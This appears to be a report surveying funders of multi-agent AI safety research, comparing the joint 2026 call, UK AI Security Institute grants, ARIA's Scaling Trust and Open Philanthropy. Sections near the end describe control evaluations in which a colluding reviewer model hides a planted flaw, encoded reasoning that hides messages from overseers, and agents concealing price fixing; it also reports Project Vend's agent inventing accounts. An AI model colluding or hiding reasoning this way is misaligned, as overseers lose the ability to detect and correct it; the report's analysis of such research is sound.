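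Testbeds logically come before the research that uses them, but the partners expected to make all the awards at about the same time. A testbed that takes two years to build would therefore arrive too late for the projects funded alongside it. The partners tried to reduce this problem by encouraging teams to collaborate and by letting applicants in the other clusters request a testbed. Funding the testbeds a year earlier might have been better.

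**The science of agent networks** is the study of how the properties of individual agents produce the behaviour of a group. One question is whether populations go through "phase transitions", sudden changes like the one between 8% and 12% in the rumour example, and whether researchers can predict them from the number, variety and connections of the agents. The partners also wanted to know how an agent's readiness to cooperate affects the whole system, which extends the foundation's 2025 interest in propensities to a larger scale.

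**Agent infrastructure** means the shared systems that let agents identify themselves, build reputations and make commitments. One question is how a reputation can work for an agent that its owner can copy or delete. If an agent makes $50 from a fraud and gets a bad rating, its owner can delete it and launch a copy with a clean record. A deposit of more than $50, which the owner loses if someone proves the fraud, would remove the profit, but it would also keep out honest sellers who cannot afford it.

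The partners preferred to test and strengthen existing infrastructure. They argued that companies are adopting protocols quickly, that these protocols tend to be designed for usefulness ahead of security, and that a safer replacement would struggle once everyone uses the old one.

**Oversight and control** covers ways for people to notice, understand and limit harmful behaviour in agent populations already in use. One question is how investigators can trace a failure to specific agents when it arose from thousands of interactions. This matters for assigning responsibility as well as for fixing the failure, because the agents have different owners, and each owner may be able to show that its own agent followed the rules.

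### What the partners would not fund

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* lists ten exclusions. Some carry over from 2025, such as single-agent safety work and commercial product development. The exclusion of "toy systems" made the most difference to theorists and people who run game experiments.

A toy system is one that does not involve the most advanced agents under realistic conditions. The partners' examples include simple auctions and repeated matrix games, in which players choose repeatedly from a small table of options. A project that uses a toy system can still qualify if the applicant has a "concrete and credible methodology" for extending the results to populations of agents that use language, tools and lasting memory in realistic environments.

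The objection to matrix games is understandable. In a matrix game, the experimenter tells each player its two options and the payoff of each. An agent managing a fishing company would have to discover for itself that it was in a dilemma, and it could respond in many other ways, such as writing to the other company or complaining to a regulator. Whether behaviour in the simple game predicts behaviour in the complicated one is disputed, and the partners expect applicants to show that it does.

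They also excluded purely conceptual, philosophical or policy work with no technical element and no plausible route to technical implementation. In 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation supported a scoping study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute on the risks that interacting agents may pose to international peace. The subject suits the joint call well, but the study would probably have been out of scope because it aimed to inform diplomats.

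In 2025, AI for human cooperation was one of the Cooperative AI Foundation's eight research areas, and the foundation gave climate change and armed conflict as examples of suitable subjects. That year it funded a project to test AI-assisted negotiation with teams of frontline negotiators. The joint call excludes such projects because their main purpose is to help people cooperate, not to make interacting AI systems safer.

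The foundation may still be interested in human cooperation. The partners said they had excluded some topics because people were pursuing them through other channels, but did not identify which ones. The joint call also had to suit five organisations, and the foundation can still fund the subject on its own.

### Where the agenda still calls for theory

The partners were "especially interested in work that combines theoretical insight with empirical evaluation" on agent networks. They also wanted models that predict how a group's abilities change as it grows, and accepted theoretical analysis of the safety of agent protocols in place of experiments.

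Their most theoretical request was for a formal definition of collective agency, meaning the conditions under which a group of agents has a goal of its own. According to Schmidt Sciences, existing definitions either require an infeasible number of observations and interventions or depend on abstractions that are hard to apply in practice. For example, testing a group of 20 agents with every possible combination of them switched on or off would take 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, runs, and a useful theory would identify a small subset of runs that is enough.

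So theory is still welcome when it gives experimenters something to measure or engineers something to build. The 2025 rules only asked theorists to explain how their results would generalise, whereas the joint call requires them to engage with the most advanced agents or offer a credible method for doing so. This is a substantial move toward experiments, although part of it may reflect the new partners' preferences.

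### Three projects under both sets of rules

Three hypothetical projects show how much the rules changed. The verdicts on them are estimates, since reviewers would also judge the quality of the team and the plan.

| Project | 2025 rules | 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem on conditional commitments | Passes if the applicant explains why it should generalise | Fails alone; passes with a credible route to realistic agents |
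| Two language models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma | Can pass if the test is well designed | Fails |
| A market of agents with different owners | Passes if it tests a general hypothesis | Passes |

The theorem could concern the fishing game. Each company hands its decision to a short program that both companies can read. The program holds back if the other company's program is identical to it and overfishes otherwise. If both companies submit this program, each earns 3. If A submits anything else, B's program overfishes, and A earns at most 1. Neither company gains by switching programs, so cooperation is an equilibrium even if they play only once. The idea goes back to the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, whose 2004 work the partners cite.

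The Cooperative AI Foundation had asked in 2025 for theoretical and experimental work on commitments between agents, so the theorem fits the subject. The applicant would have to address some obvious weaknesses. Two programs that behave identically but differ by one character would not recognise each other, and a language model is very different from a short program that a rival can read. The foundation also tended to favour problems with more than two agents.

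The 2026 agenda explicitly includes mutually conditional commitments, but a proof about two players with two options is a toy system unless the applicant can extend it. The applicant could propose having language-model agents delegate the decision to small programs that others can check, and then testing this among many agents with tools and memory. The theorem would then be the first part of a larger project that also needs engineers.

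In the second project, two language models play a prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds and the researchers record how often each cooperates. In 2025 the project fell under the high-priority area on propensities. The Cooperative AI Foundation could have funded it if the researchers had added opponents that exploit generous players and explained why the results should apply to more complex settings.

The 2026 rules list repeated matrix games as an example of a toy system. A project that used these games to train models to be more cooperative, and tested them only in pairs, would also break the rule against work on individual agents' cooperation without an evaluation of the whole system. Meeting both rules would require a different project that studied a population in a realistic environment.

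The third project is a simulated market in which 200 agents buy and sell for 50 owners. In 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation preferred hypothesis testing to open-ended exploration, so the researchers could test whether ratings stop deterring fraud once owners can replace their agents cheaply. They would also have to show that the results apply beyond one kind of shop.

This project suits the 2026 call best because the partners include virtual marketplaces among their examples of testbeds. It could still fail if the researchers simply copied a human rating system, developed the market as a product, or solved the fraud problem by giving one operator control of every agent.

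### Google's influence on the agenda

Google DeepMind helped pay for the call, and its staff also worked on two papers in the field. *Distributional AGI Safety* has five authors, all at Google DeepMind. Two of them also contributed to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, where 7 of the 44 authors listed Google DeepMind as an affiliation. Schmidt Sciences is independent of Google, although Eric Schmidt used to run the company.

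This is a potential problem because Google sells AI agents and would benefit from research that avoids awkward questions. Two choices in the agenda happen to suit Google. The partners preferred strengthening existing protocols to replacing them, and their example was A2A, a protocol for communication between agents that Google introduced in 2025. They also excluded technical work on "agentic inequality" and power concentration, including work on who gets to deploy the most capable agents. Hammond and colleagues had listed agentic inequality among the ethical implications of multi-agent systems, so the partners knew about the subject when they excluded it.

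Both choices have innocent explanations. A protocol that everyone already uses is hard to replace, and the partners called inequality a distinct agenda. The infrastructure cluster would also be an odd choice if Google were trying to protect itself, because an outside team that stress-tests A2A could embarrass the company.

Google DeepMind argues that no laboratory can solve multi-agent safety alone, and that a diverse community of independent researchers is needed to keep safety standards transparent and robust. The call's rules support this independence to some extent, since companies cannot lead projects and researchers normally keep the intellectual property from awards made by Schmidt Sciences. Developers also know more than most academics about how people will use agents, so an agenda written without them might be less realistic.

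The partner that funds a project may attach its own conditions, so a researcher funded by Google could work under different terms from one funded by Schmidt Sciences.

Google's influence is probably a bigger problem for the choice of topics than for the results. Universities have some practice in defending their right to publish, but that right doesn't help a study that was never funded. Few organisations pay for multi-agent safety, so researchers have good reason to adapt their plans to the largest call available. The partners could answer part of the concern by publishing who paid for each award and on what conditions, but work on power concentration would still need another funder.

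## Government programmes for interacting AI agents

Public funders don't sell AI agents, which makes them attractive to researchers who worry about Google's influence on the joint call. Two British bodies have funded work on interacting agents. The AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is a government body that tests advanced AI models and gives grants to outside researchers. ARIA, which also took part in the joint call, runs a larger programme to help AI agents make secure agreements.

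| Programme | Money | First awards | Place of interacting agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | Up to £4m | 20 projects | 3 projects, judging by titles |
| Alignment Project | Over £27m | About 60 projects | Not one of the two stated goals |
| Scaling Trust (ARIA) | £49.8m | 7 tooling projects, 2 theory teams | The purpose of the programme |

The institute's two programmes fund safety research, while ARIA mainly funds infrastructure (tools and shared systems that agents can use), so its £49.8 million is not directly comparable with the other sums.

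### Three systemic safety grants out of twenty

The British government wrote in *Systemic AI safety fast grants* that its AI Safety Institute had so far concentrated on how AI models could be misused or cause accidental harm. The government wanted to add research on the systems and infrastructure in which people use the models, because the danger depends on those too. The institute offered seed grants of £200,000 for 12 months and planned larger awards in later rounds, according to a notice titled *AI Safety Institute* from C2D3, a data science centre at Cambridge.

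"Systemic" is a wider term than "multi-agent". If every hospital in a region relies on the same faulty diagnostic model, the failure is systemic but involves only one AI system. One objective in the AI Security Institute's *Grants* was to investigate how AI systems interact with their social, economic and technical surroundings. Those surroundings can include other AI systems, but applicants did not have to study them.

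More than 300 teams applied. Over 150 outside reviewers cut the field to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute chose 20, as it reported in the AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*. Three of the titles clearly concern several interacting agents:

- Yali Du of King's College London is evaluating how systems of generative agents cooperate.
- Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone, Vaishak Belle and Shay Cohen of Edinburgh are studying AI agents in competitive and cooperative games.
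- Syed Zaidi, Zeinab Nizami and Maryam Hafeez of Leeds are studying strategic decisions and cooperation among AI agents in telecoms.

A fourth project, on trustworthy agents for checking information, may also involve several agents. An Oxford project on agents that operate a computer probably does not belong, because it concerns what an agent does to the operating system.

Telecoms is a good setting for this research because operators share a physical resource. Suppose two companies' agents control neighbouring radio masts. Each agent can improve its own signal by transmitting at higher power, but this interferes with the other's signal. If both do it, the companies pay for more electricity and neither gets a clearer signal. This has the same structure as the fishing game, and existing regulators could impose a limit.

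The three grants were worth up to £200,000 each, or at most £600,000 in total. The Cooperative AI Foundation, the field's dedicated charity, awarded £657,000 in 2024, so a programme with a much broader purpose may have spent nearly as much on interacting agents. The grants also show that some capable researchers were interested in the subject and were looking for money outside the foundation.

The three titles suggest mostly experimental work that tests situations drawn from game theory. The institute wanted to learn how competition or collusion might emerge among agents in games "without designer intent". The most clearly theoretical of the 20 awards is a project on hard choices by Nick Hawes, a roboticist, and Ruth Chang, a philosopher, both at Oxford. It is about how a single AI system should decide when neither option is better.

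The institute opened a Challenge Fund in March 2025, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000. Its summary of the fund listed cyber-attacks, misuse, attempts to bypass safeguards, and failures in finance, healthcare and energy. The list did not include interacting agents, but applicants could propose other topics relevant to safe AI. The institute also has more than 100 technical staff, whose work does not appear in award lists.

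### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute's larger programme, the Alignment Project, is mostly about the relation between an AI system and the people it should serve, which Dafoe and colleagues call "vertical", rather than interactions between AI agents. Applicants had to address one of two questions set out in the institute's *Our priority research areas*. The first was how to prevent AI systems from doing things that endanger collective security even when they try to, and the second was how to design systems that do not try.

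The project began in July 2025 with over £15 million. By 20 February 2026 the total had passed £27 million, according to the government announcement *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also backers, so researchers who want to avoid AI company money cannot assume that a government programme is free of it. The public backers include Canada's AI safety institute, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR and the Australian government's AI safety institute.

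The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The AI Security Institute invited 101 applicants to write full proposals and funded 60 of them, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Its staff helped the 101 applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers judged the proposals. If the 60 projects shared £27 million equally, each would receive £450,000. The Cooperative AI Foundation adopted a similar two-stage process in 2025 but had far fewer good proposals.

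The institute described three of the winning projects in detail, including one in economic theory. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying two fields to AI: mechanism design and information design, which concerns who learns what and when. They plan to study how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users over time, and how to design the "rules of the game" around systems already in use.

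Their other topic, memory design, could greatly affect how agents deal with each other. Suppose an inventor wants to sell a secret design. A buyer will not pay without seeing it, and a human engineer who has seen it cannot forget it, so the buyer could refuse the deal and use the idea anyway. An AI agent could inspect the design, report whether it works and then lose its memory of the details. This would change which deals are possible, and researchers can work out much of the theory before anybody builds such an agent.

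Another winner is LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Although the two AI components interact, one developer controls both, so this is research on making a single system trustworthy. If it counted as multi-agent safety, so would work on almost any modern AI system.

Theory is prominent across the Alignment Project. The AI Security Institute's listed advisers include two theoretical computer scientists, Shafi Goldwasser of Berkeley and Andrea Lincoln of Boston University, who both argue that alignment needs provable guarantees. Most of this theory is probably about whether a single system can be trusted, so it adds little to the game theory that the Cooperative AI Foundation used to fund.

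The AI Security Institute had promised a second round for summer 2026. It later said in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The February announcement described the £27 million as available, but according to the later notice, the first round had awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects. If the later notice is right, the first round used up the money, which is probably why there was no second round.

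### ARIA's reasons for Scaling Trust

ARIA's 2025 programme thesis, *Scaling Trust*, starts from the observation that people spend a lot of effort finding someone to deal with, negotiating terms and enforcing the agreement. Economists call these transaction costs. ARIA expects AI agents to reduce them greatly, but only if an agent can safely deal with strangers whose agents may be dishonest.

ARIA divided the problem into alignment (agents want what their owners want), intelligence (they can do the task) and coordination (they can deal with others who have competing goals). It chose to fund coordination because industry was already working on the other two. ARIA claims that researchers can make progress on coordination even with "'stupid' and 'misaligned'" agents.

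The fine in the fishing game works on both kind and selfish agents, as long as they care about the payoff. Banks likewise do not need honest customers, because a payment system can check the balance before moving the money.

But a secure agreement binds an agent only to the terms it accepted. If a misaligned agent accepts terms that are bad for its owner, better enforcement makes the mistake harder to undo. ARIA partly recognises this, since it also funds tools that help agents find out what their owners want. It leaves the broader alignment problem to other programmes, including its own Safeguarded AI. So coordination can be studied separately from alignment, but whether the results are safe to use still depends on alignment.

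ARIA first tested the idea behind its Scaling Trust programme with small grants. *Trust Everything, Everywhere* (2025), published that October, called for three-month projects, which ran from December 2025 to February 2026. The main call, *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026), opened on 10 February 2026 and closed six weeks later. It offered £100,000 to £3 million per team for tools and for fundamental research. The programme's third part is the Arena, a competition in which agents will test the tools against opponents.

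### How two agents could make a deal without trusting each other

ARIA wants agents to handle a deal in four steps. For example, a carmaker's agent looking for low-carbon steel might find a steelmaker it has never dealt with.

1. **Gathering requirements.** The carmaker's agent turns its owner's vague wishes into a precise security policy: the steel must be low-carbon, and the steelmaker must not learn how many cars the company plans to build. The steelmaker's agent does the same for its owner, who does not want outsiders to see the accounts.
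2. **Negotiating.** The agents combine their two policies into one that both can accept. For example, the steelmaker will prove that its steel is low-carbon, and the carmaker will learn only whether the proof is valid.
3. **Designing the protocol.** An agent first plans the exchange as though a perfectly honest auditor could read the accounts and answer yes or no. It then looks for cryptography that can do the auditor's job, and writes the software.
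4. **Reporting.** Each agent gives its owner a short, convincing account of what happened, which the owner can check.

The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), a collaboration led from Cambridge, is one of the teams working on the third step, which is the hardest. It received £2.4 million from ARIA. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann, one of its leaders, explains the plan for steel in *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)* (2026). He notes that a laboratory can often tell from a sample how a company made its steel, but cannot tell how much carbon was emitted in producing the electricity and hydrogen used.

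The steelmaker's payments are better evidence. Steelmakers usually use coke, a fuel made from coal, while a cleaner method uses hydrogen and an electric furnace. The steelmaker's agent can download a list of transactions from its bank, with cryptographic proof that the list came from the bank. The agent matches each payment to a digital invoice stating what the steelmaker bought and the emissions involved. The hydrogen supplier can attach a similar proof about its own electricity.

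The agent then combines everything into a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Goldwasser, the Alignment Project adviser, helped invent these proofs in the 1980s.

As a simplified example of what the proof might contain, suppose a tonne of low-carbon steel takes 50 kg of hydrogen. A company that sold 20,000 tonnes of this steel would need to have bought at least 1,000 tonnes of hydrogen. If it bought 600 tonnes, that is enough for only 12,000 tonnes of steel, and the company may have bought the other 8,000 from a dirtier producer and relabelled them. The zero-knowledge proof would show that the company bought enough hydrogen for all the steel it sold, without revealing either figure.

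Kleppmann acknowledges that the steelmaker must also rule out this kind of resale, and that everything depends on trusting the bank's digital certificate. Proving that something did not happen is also difficult. A list of payments from one account can prove that the company bought hydrogen, but to prove that it bought no coke, the company must include all its accounts, and somebody has to vouch that there are no others.

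In *Trust infrastructure for AI agents*, CCTI aims to verify such claims "without trusted intermediaries". Kleppmann's version is more modest, because he expects to use evidence from banks, trusted sensors, government websites and certification bodies. This would still be useful, because it would replace a costly inspection of each factory with routine records from institutions that have no particular stake in the deal.

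Whether the proof is worth making depends on its cost. Suppose low-carbon steel costs £660 a tonne to make and the carmaker would pay £700 for it, while ordinary steel costs £580 and the carmaker would pay £600. If the carmaker thinks only half of the sellers who advertise low-carbon steel are honest, it will pay at most £650. Honest sellers would lose £10 a tonne at that price, so they leave the market. The carmaker buys ordinary steel instead, and the two sides gain £20 a tonne between them. With a convincing proof, they could trade low-carbon steel and gain £40. They should therefore pay for the proof if it costs less than £20 a tonne, or £20,000 on an order of 1,000 tonnes.

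CCTI plans to build game-theoretic models that help agents decide which further evidence is worth obtaining. It will also run prototypes with language models to measure how much the cryptography helps agents that do not trust each other to reach agreement. These tests could show that the theory is wrong, for example if agents ignore a valid proof or accept a persuasive lie without asking for proof.

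### The Arena

ARIA distinguishes benchmarks, which score one agent on a specific ability without live interaction, from challenges, in which several agents interact, each with a task and a security policy to follow. Agents earn marks for completing the task (utility) and for following the policy (security). Some teams take part as attackers, whose only aim is to make another agent break its policy.

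The thesis suggests a challenge in which each agent has a list of private items. The agents score if they find the items they have in common, and lose if anyone learns more than that. Two agents arranging a meeting face this problem, since they need to find an hour when both owners are free without revealing the rest of the owners' calendars.

The challenge tests whether an agent notices that an obvious method of finding a shared free hour is unsafe. In that method, each agent turns its free hours into scrambled codes, and the agents compare codes. The same hour always produces the same code, and a working week has only about 40 hours, so either agent could scramble all 40, compare the results with the other's codes and read the whole calendar. A better protocol mixes a secret key from each agent into every code, so that neither can produce the codes alone.

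ARIA intends to go well beyond such puzzles with the Arena, a physical space in Britain where AI agents will run organisations in a small economy, operate machines and sell real products. The thesis took inspiration from Project Vend, in which Anthropic let an AI agent run a vending machine. The agent adapted creatively to customers but also invented accounts, set wrong prices and gave too many discounts. In the Arena, many agents will deal with one another as well as with customers, while attackers look for weaknesses.

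The competition has an initial prize fund of £8 million, and winners must release their agents as open source to receive the prize money. ARIA now expects to open the Arena in early 2027 instead of the third quarter of 2026, as originally planned. The first tools ARIA funded are meant to compete there, but some of those projects may end before it opens because the call allowed projects as short as three months.

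A larger weakness of the February call is that it scores only whether each agent serves and protects its own owner. If two sellers' agents quietly kept prices high, both would score well as long as they completed their tasks and leaked no private data, even though buyers would pay too much. Overfishing would also go unnoticed if every company's agent met its target for the season. The Arena could catch such failures if ARIA also scored the whole economy, for example by comparing prices with those in a competitive market.

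### More tools than theory so far

ARIA wanted theory and testing to develop together. It wrote in the call that "empirical iteration without theory is guesswork" and that one impossibility proof can rule out a whole family of designs.

ARIA expected to fund four to six tooling teams at £200,000 to £2 million each, for a total of £0.8 million to £12 million. For fundamental research, it planned to fund three centres at £2 million to £3 million each and four to twelve smaller teams at £100,000 to £300,000 each, for a total of £6.4 million to £12.6 million. One of the centres was to study physical security, such as tamper-resistant sensors, so not all of this research was strictly theory.

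Among the first awards, ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven tooling projects, one more than planned, and describes two theory teams. ARIA was still inviting applications for the three research centres after making these awards. Despite its name, CCTI is one of the tooling projects, and its £2.4 million award exceeds the stated maximum for that track.

One reason may be the six-week deadline, which leaves little time to plan a new research centre and recruit people to run it, whereas an engineering team can propose the next stage of something it is already building. There may also be a shortage of suitable theorists, since the work requires people who understand both cryptography and AI. ARIA now reviews applications every quarter. The latest deadline was 31 October 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, so later awards may change the balance.

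The two theory teams use cryptography and complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. They ask whether confidentiality can be built into AI itself. They also study "self-proving" models, which learn to produce a checkable proof along with each answer. If such a model solves an equation, a simple program can verify the proof, so the user does not have to trust the model. Conitzer's laboratory instead uses game theory, where the main question is what self-interested agents will choose to do.

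Among the tooling projects, Tariq Elahi's team at Edinburgh is building a security reasoner for multi-agent protocols, and Samuele Marro's team at the Institute for Decentralized AI is working on ways to design interaction protocols automatically. Amanda Prorok's team at Cambridge is embedding watermarks in the movements of robots. The company Matta is providing manufacturing data for others to use. These projects would help agents from different owners deal with each other, but they mostly do not study how groups of agents go wrong.

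ARIA's programme directors have a lot of control over what it funds. The director of Scaling Trust, Alex Obadia, co-founded Flashbots, a company that works on the Ethereum blockchain. The programme's technical adviser is a cryptographer. Their backgrounds probably help explain why ARIA treats trust between agents as a problem for cryptography and secure hardware. An economist in the director's role might have put more money into courts, insurance or reputation systems for agents.

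### Infrastructure can work against oversight

ARIA expects the technology to begin at about level 3 to 5 on the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (a proven system in use), and aims to reach level 7, a prototype that works in realistic conditions. It will also judge tools partly by how many outside organisations adopt them. These are sensible aims for infrastructure, but a successful product would not necessarily show how likely agents are to collude or fight.

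Some of the results will still count as safety research. Attackers in the Arena should reveal weaknesses that appear only when agents interact, and anyone can study the open-source tools. The programme also helps with two of the risk factors that Hammond and colleagues identified, information asymmetries and the difficulty of making credible commitments. For example, if the steelmaker can prove its claim, that removes one reason for deals to fail.

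The same tools can help agents do harm, and not only through binding threats. ARIA's thesis lists new abilities that it calls the "AI Advantage", including hidden messages that "conceal the true nature of interactions" from oversight. Two agents could use such messages to hide price fixing.

Scaling Trust is in some tension with the joint call that its thesis helped inspire. The call's partners want investigators to be able to trace a failure through thousands of interactions, and strong privacy between agents could make that much harder. Zero-knowledge proofs might allow a compromise, in which agents prove to a regulator that they followed the rules without disclosing their business. But someone would first have to write rules precise enough for agents to prove compliance, which is difficult for collusion that needs no explicit agreement.

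It is also unclear how much money ARIA has added for safety research. Its contribution to the joint call may come out of the £49.8 million for Scaling Trust, and it also backs the Alignment Project. Adding up the three programmes' totals could therefore count some money twice.

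## Open Philanthropy and other general funders of AI safety

Open Philanthropy was the largest private funder of AI safety research from 2023 to 2026, but had no programme on interacting agents. It recommends grants that donors, chiefly Good Ventures, pay for. In late 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving. It has directed more than $4 billion since 2014 to causes including global health, biosecurity and AI, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025).

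### Two requests in November 2023

*Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023) announced that Open Philanthropy was seeking proposals for benchmarks, or standard tests, of language-model agents and for studies of how language models affect the real world. The requests were meant to help settle a disagreement among experts in 2023. Some expected AI systems to outperform professionals at almost everything within decades, while others thought language models would soon hit fundamental limits.

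The benchmark request closed in July 2024 after Open Philanthropy had funded $25 million in grants, about 30 times what the Cooperative AI Foundation awarded that year. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether agents would soon be able to replace people in large professions, cause destruction on a huge scale, or greatly speed up research. Applicants had to build a set of tasks in which an agent acts on something outside itself, such as a computer or the internet, and report how at least one agent performed.

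Open Philanthropy cared most about construct validity, meaning how closely a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Chess would be a poor test because nobody knows what a given level of chess skill implies about an agent's effect on the economy. The hardest tasks also had to be important, and would ideally take a human expert at least a few hours.

Scores also had to rise gradually as models improved. On a 50-step task where any mistake means failure, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds about 8% of the time, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds about 61% of the time. Because all-or-nothing scoring can make a small improvement look like a sudden leap, Open Philanthropy suggested giving partial credit.

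These standards left little room for multi-agent safety. Open Philanthropy held artificial settings such as games to a higher bar. One of its examples of a test with a doubtful connection to the real world was *Hoodwinked*, a game in which language models deceive one another to hide a murder. Open Philanthropy also excluded tests of a model's values or alignment, so in the Cooperative AI Foundation's terms, it would fund tests of capabilities but not propensities. A test of how well an agent negotiates could have qualified, because many jobs involve negotiation, but a test of whether agents choose to share a fishery fairly could not.

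Open Philanthropy's grants included $2,077,350 to New York University for a benchmark of agents' skill at cyber operations and $1,045,620 to Princeton for one on software engineering. Both benchmarks measure how well an agent does a job, not how it behaves toward other agents.

Open Philanthropy's second request, *Studying and Forecasting the Real-World Impacts of Systems Built from LLMs*, closed in May 2024 after only $2 million in grants. It suggested opinion polls, expert forecasts, interviews with people who deploy agents, and randomised trials of whether AI makes workers more productive. The interviews could have covered agents that deal with other companies' agents, but hardly any such agents existed in 2023.

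### Twenty-one areas in 2025

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy opened a much larger request for proposals. It expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months on grants of $50,000 to $5 million, and had more available if the applications were good enough. The request, *Technical AI Safety Research* (2025), lists 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy favoured eight of them and set a high bar for proposals in three. The areas include making models misbehave, preventing misbehaviour, and understanding what happens inside models. None is about negotiation, conflict or cooperation between agents with different owners.

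Open Philanthropy's main worry was that an AI system might develop goals that conflict with those of its developers and users. It wanted some methods that would work on agents of roughly human ability and others that would still work on far more capable systems. It also asked for theoretical work for the same purpose, such as studying why models generalise well or badly from their training. Little on its list of research areas suited game theorists.

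Interacting agents appear in two of the favourite areas as a threat to human oversight. One is control evaluations, which test whether a company's safeguards would hold even if its AI systems tried to sabotage it.

Suppose one copy of a model writes 100 programs, one of which contains a deliberate flaw. A second copy ranks the programs by how suspicious they look, and people have time to check ten. An honest, competent reviewer ranks the flawed program near the top, where people find it, but a reviewer that colludes with the writer ranks it last, so they never check it. Checking ten programs at random would catch the flaw 10% of the time, so using the colluding reviewer is worse than using no reviewer.

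In a control evaluation, a "red team" decides how the untrustworthy models behave and a "blue team" designs the safeguards. The blue team might add random checks, or use a weaker but more trusted model as the reviewer.

The other area is encoded reasoning, in which a model hides information in ordinary-looking text. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the guide to the 21 areas, gives the example of a model that stores part of a calculation in its choice between "Sure" and "Alright". Ten such choices could encode any of 1,024 messages. Models could use these codes to coordinate without their overseers noticing. A second model can paraphrase each message, which should destroy the code while keeping the meaning. Open Philanthropy wanted to fund research on paraphrasing methods that do this reliably.

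One developer owns all the agents in these examples. Research on hidden messages could still help when the agents belong to rival companies, since regulators would want to detect the same codes.

### Few grants for groups of agents

Before 2023, the closest thing to a grant for research on conflict between AI systems was Open Philanthropy's $1 million over two years to the Effective Altruism Foundation, whose research group later became the Center on Long-Term Risk. The money supported some of the foundation's research and its general operations. Open Philanthropy said it was ambivalent about the foundation's work, which emphasised the risk of future suffering, because such speculative work could backfire if its supporters communicated it carelessly. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage people with different values to pursue shared objectives.

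The clearest later award came in December 2025, when Pascal Poupart of Waterloo and Sriram Ganapathi of Carleton University received $412,500 over two years to work on orchestrators, systems that assign parts of a task to several AI agents and coordinate them. For example, an insurer might use one to manage agents that assess risks, answer customers and approve claims.

Poupart and Ganapathi plan to collect examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, have the system learn the rules that separate them, and then train the orchestrator to follow those rules. This could catch a privacy leak that nobody had thought to forbid. But the agents all work for the insurer, so the project does not cover agents whose owners want different things. The grant is worth about 1% of the $40 million.

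Some multi-agent work may be hard to identify because it was funded under general titles or through intermediaries. For example, Open Philanthropy gave FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, $12 million to make its own grants, so one entry on a donor's list can represent many projects. The title of the "Avoiding Encoded Reasoning in LLMs" grant on Good Ventures' list closely matches the name of one of the 21 areas, which covers both messages between models and a single model's own reasoning.

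Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) added a large amount of money for work on language models, and nearly all of it went to the problems of single systems because those were its priority. There is no sign that it took this money from multi-agent research, as it had no multi-agent programme to cut. It kept the same priority in a further 2025 request for proposals on capability evaluations, which again asked for benchmarks of what AI agents can do, this time with a focus on global catastrophic risks.

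### Should single models come first?

A good argument for this priority is that a group of agents is unlikely to be safe if its members are not. Suppose each of 200 agents independently has a 1% chance per day of pursuing a harmful goal of its own. The chance that at least one does so on a given day is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If developers cut the individual rate to 0.01%, that chance falls to about 2% without any research on groups.

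Tests of single agents are also better developed than tests of groups. A tester can give one agent a job that takes a skilled person five hours and see whether it finishes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had already written a standard format for such tasks, and the British government's AI Safety Institute was using it. No skilled person can serve as a comparison for a market of 200 agents. Results from a group also depend on its size, its rules and the models its agents run on, which makes their predictive value harder to judge.

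Some group failures may also go away without special research. In its work on jailbreaks, Open Philanthropy wanted to study only competent misbehaviour, in which a model effectively pursues a bad goal, because it expected honest mistakes to become rarer as models improve. The simulated drivers who blocked an ambulance made an honest mistake of this kind. Hammond and colleagues are similarly optimistic about coordination, but not about conflict and collusion.

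Multi-agent researchers reply that a group of individually safe agents can still be unsafe, because groups bring what Schmidt Sciences, in the agenda for the 2026 partnership, calls "qualitatively new failure modes". The language-model sellers that kept prices high did not need a harmful goal to do so. In the example of the 200 agents, buyers would still pay too much even if the individual rate were zero.

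Research on single models also depends more on research on groups of models than Open Philanthropy's list of areas suggests. If developers use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, the safety of each one depends partly on whether the systems collude.

A donor can fund both kinds of research, so the useful comparison is what an extra million dollars would achieve in each. In 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation could not find enough good proposals to spend its budget, and Open Philanthropy would probably have had the same problem. But the 2025 request also offered money to start university laboratories and research institutes, which a field with too few senior researchers needs.

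Open Philanthropy called its 21 areas "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and warned that they were not necessarily the most important ones. It did not claim to have compared single-model and multi-agent safety and found the latter less valuable. Its arguments are good reasons to spend most of the money on single models, but weak reasons to leave agents with different owners out of a list of 21 areas, especially by 2025. The evaluators' backgrounds probably explain the omission better.

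### Schmidt Sciences' own agenda

*The Science of Trustworthy AI*, which sets out Schmidt Sciences' priorities for 2026, has seven parts. The first six are about how to recognise, measure, prevent and oversee misbehaviour, mostly in single systems, and the last is on multi-agent risks. Schmidt Sciences gives the patchwork hypothesis as one reason for including multi-agent risks, and adds that no single human observer can fully anticipate or monitor what interacting systems do together.

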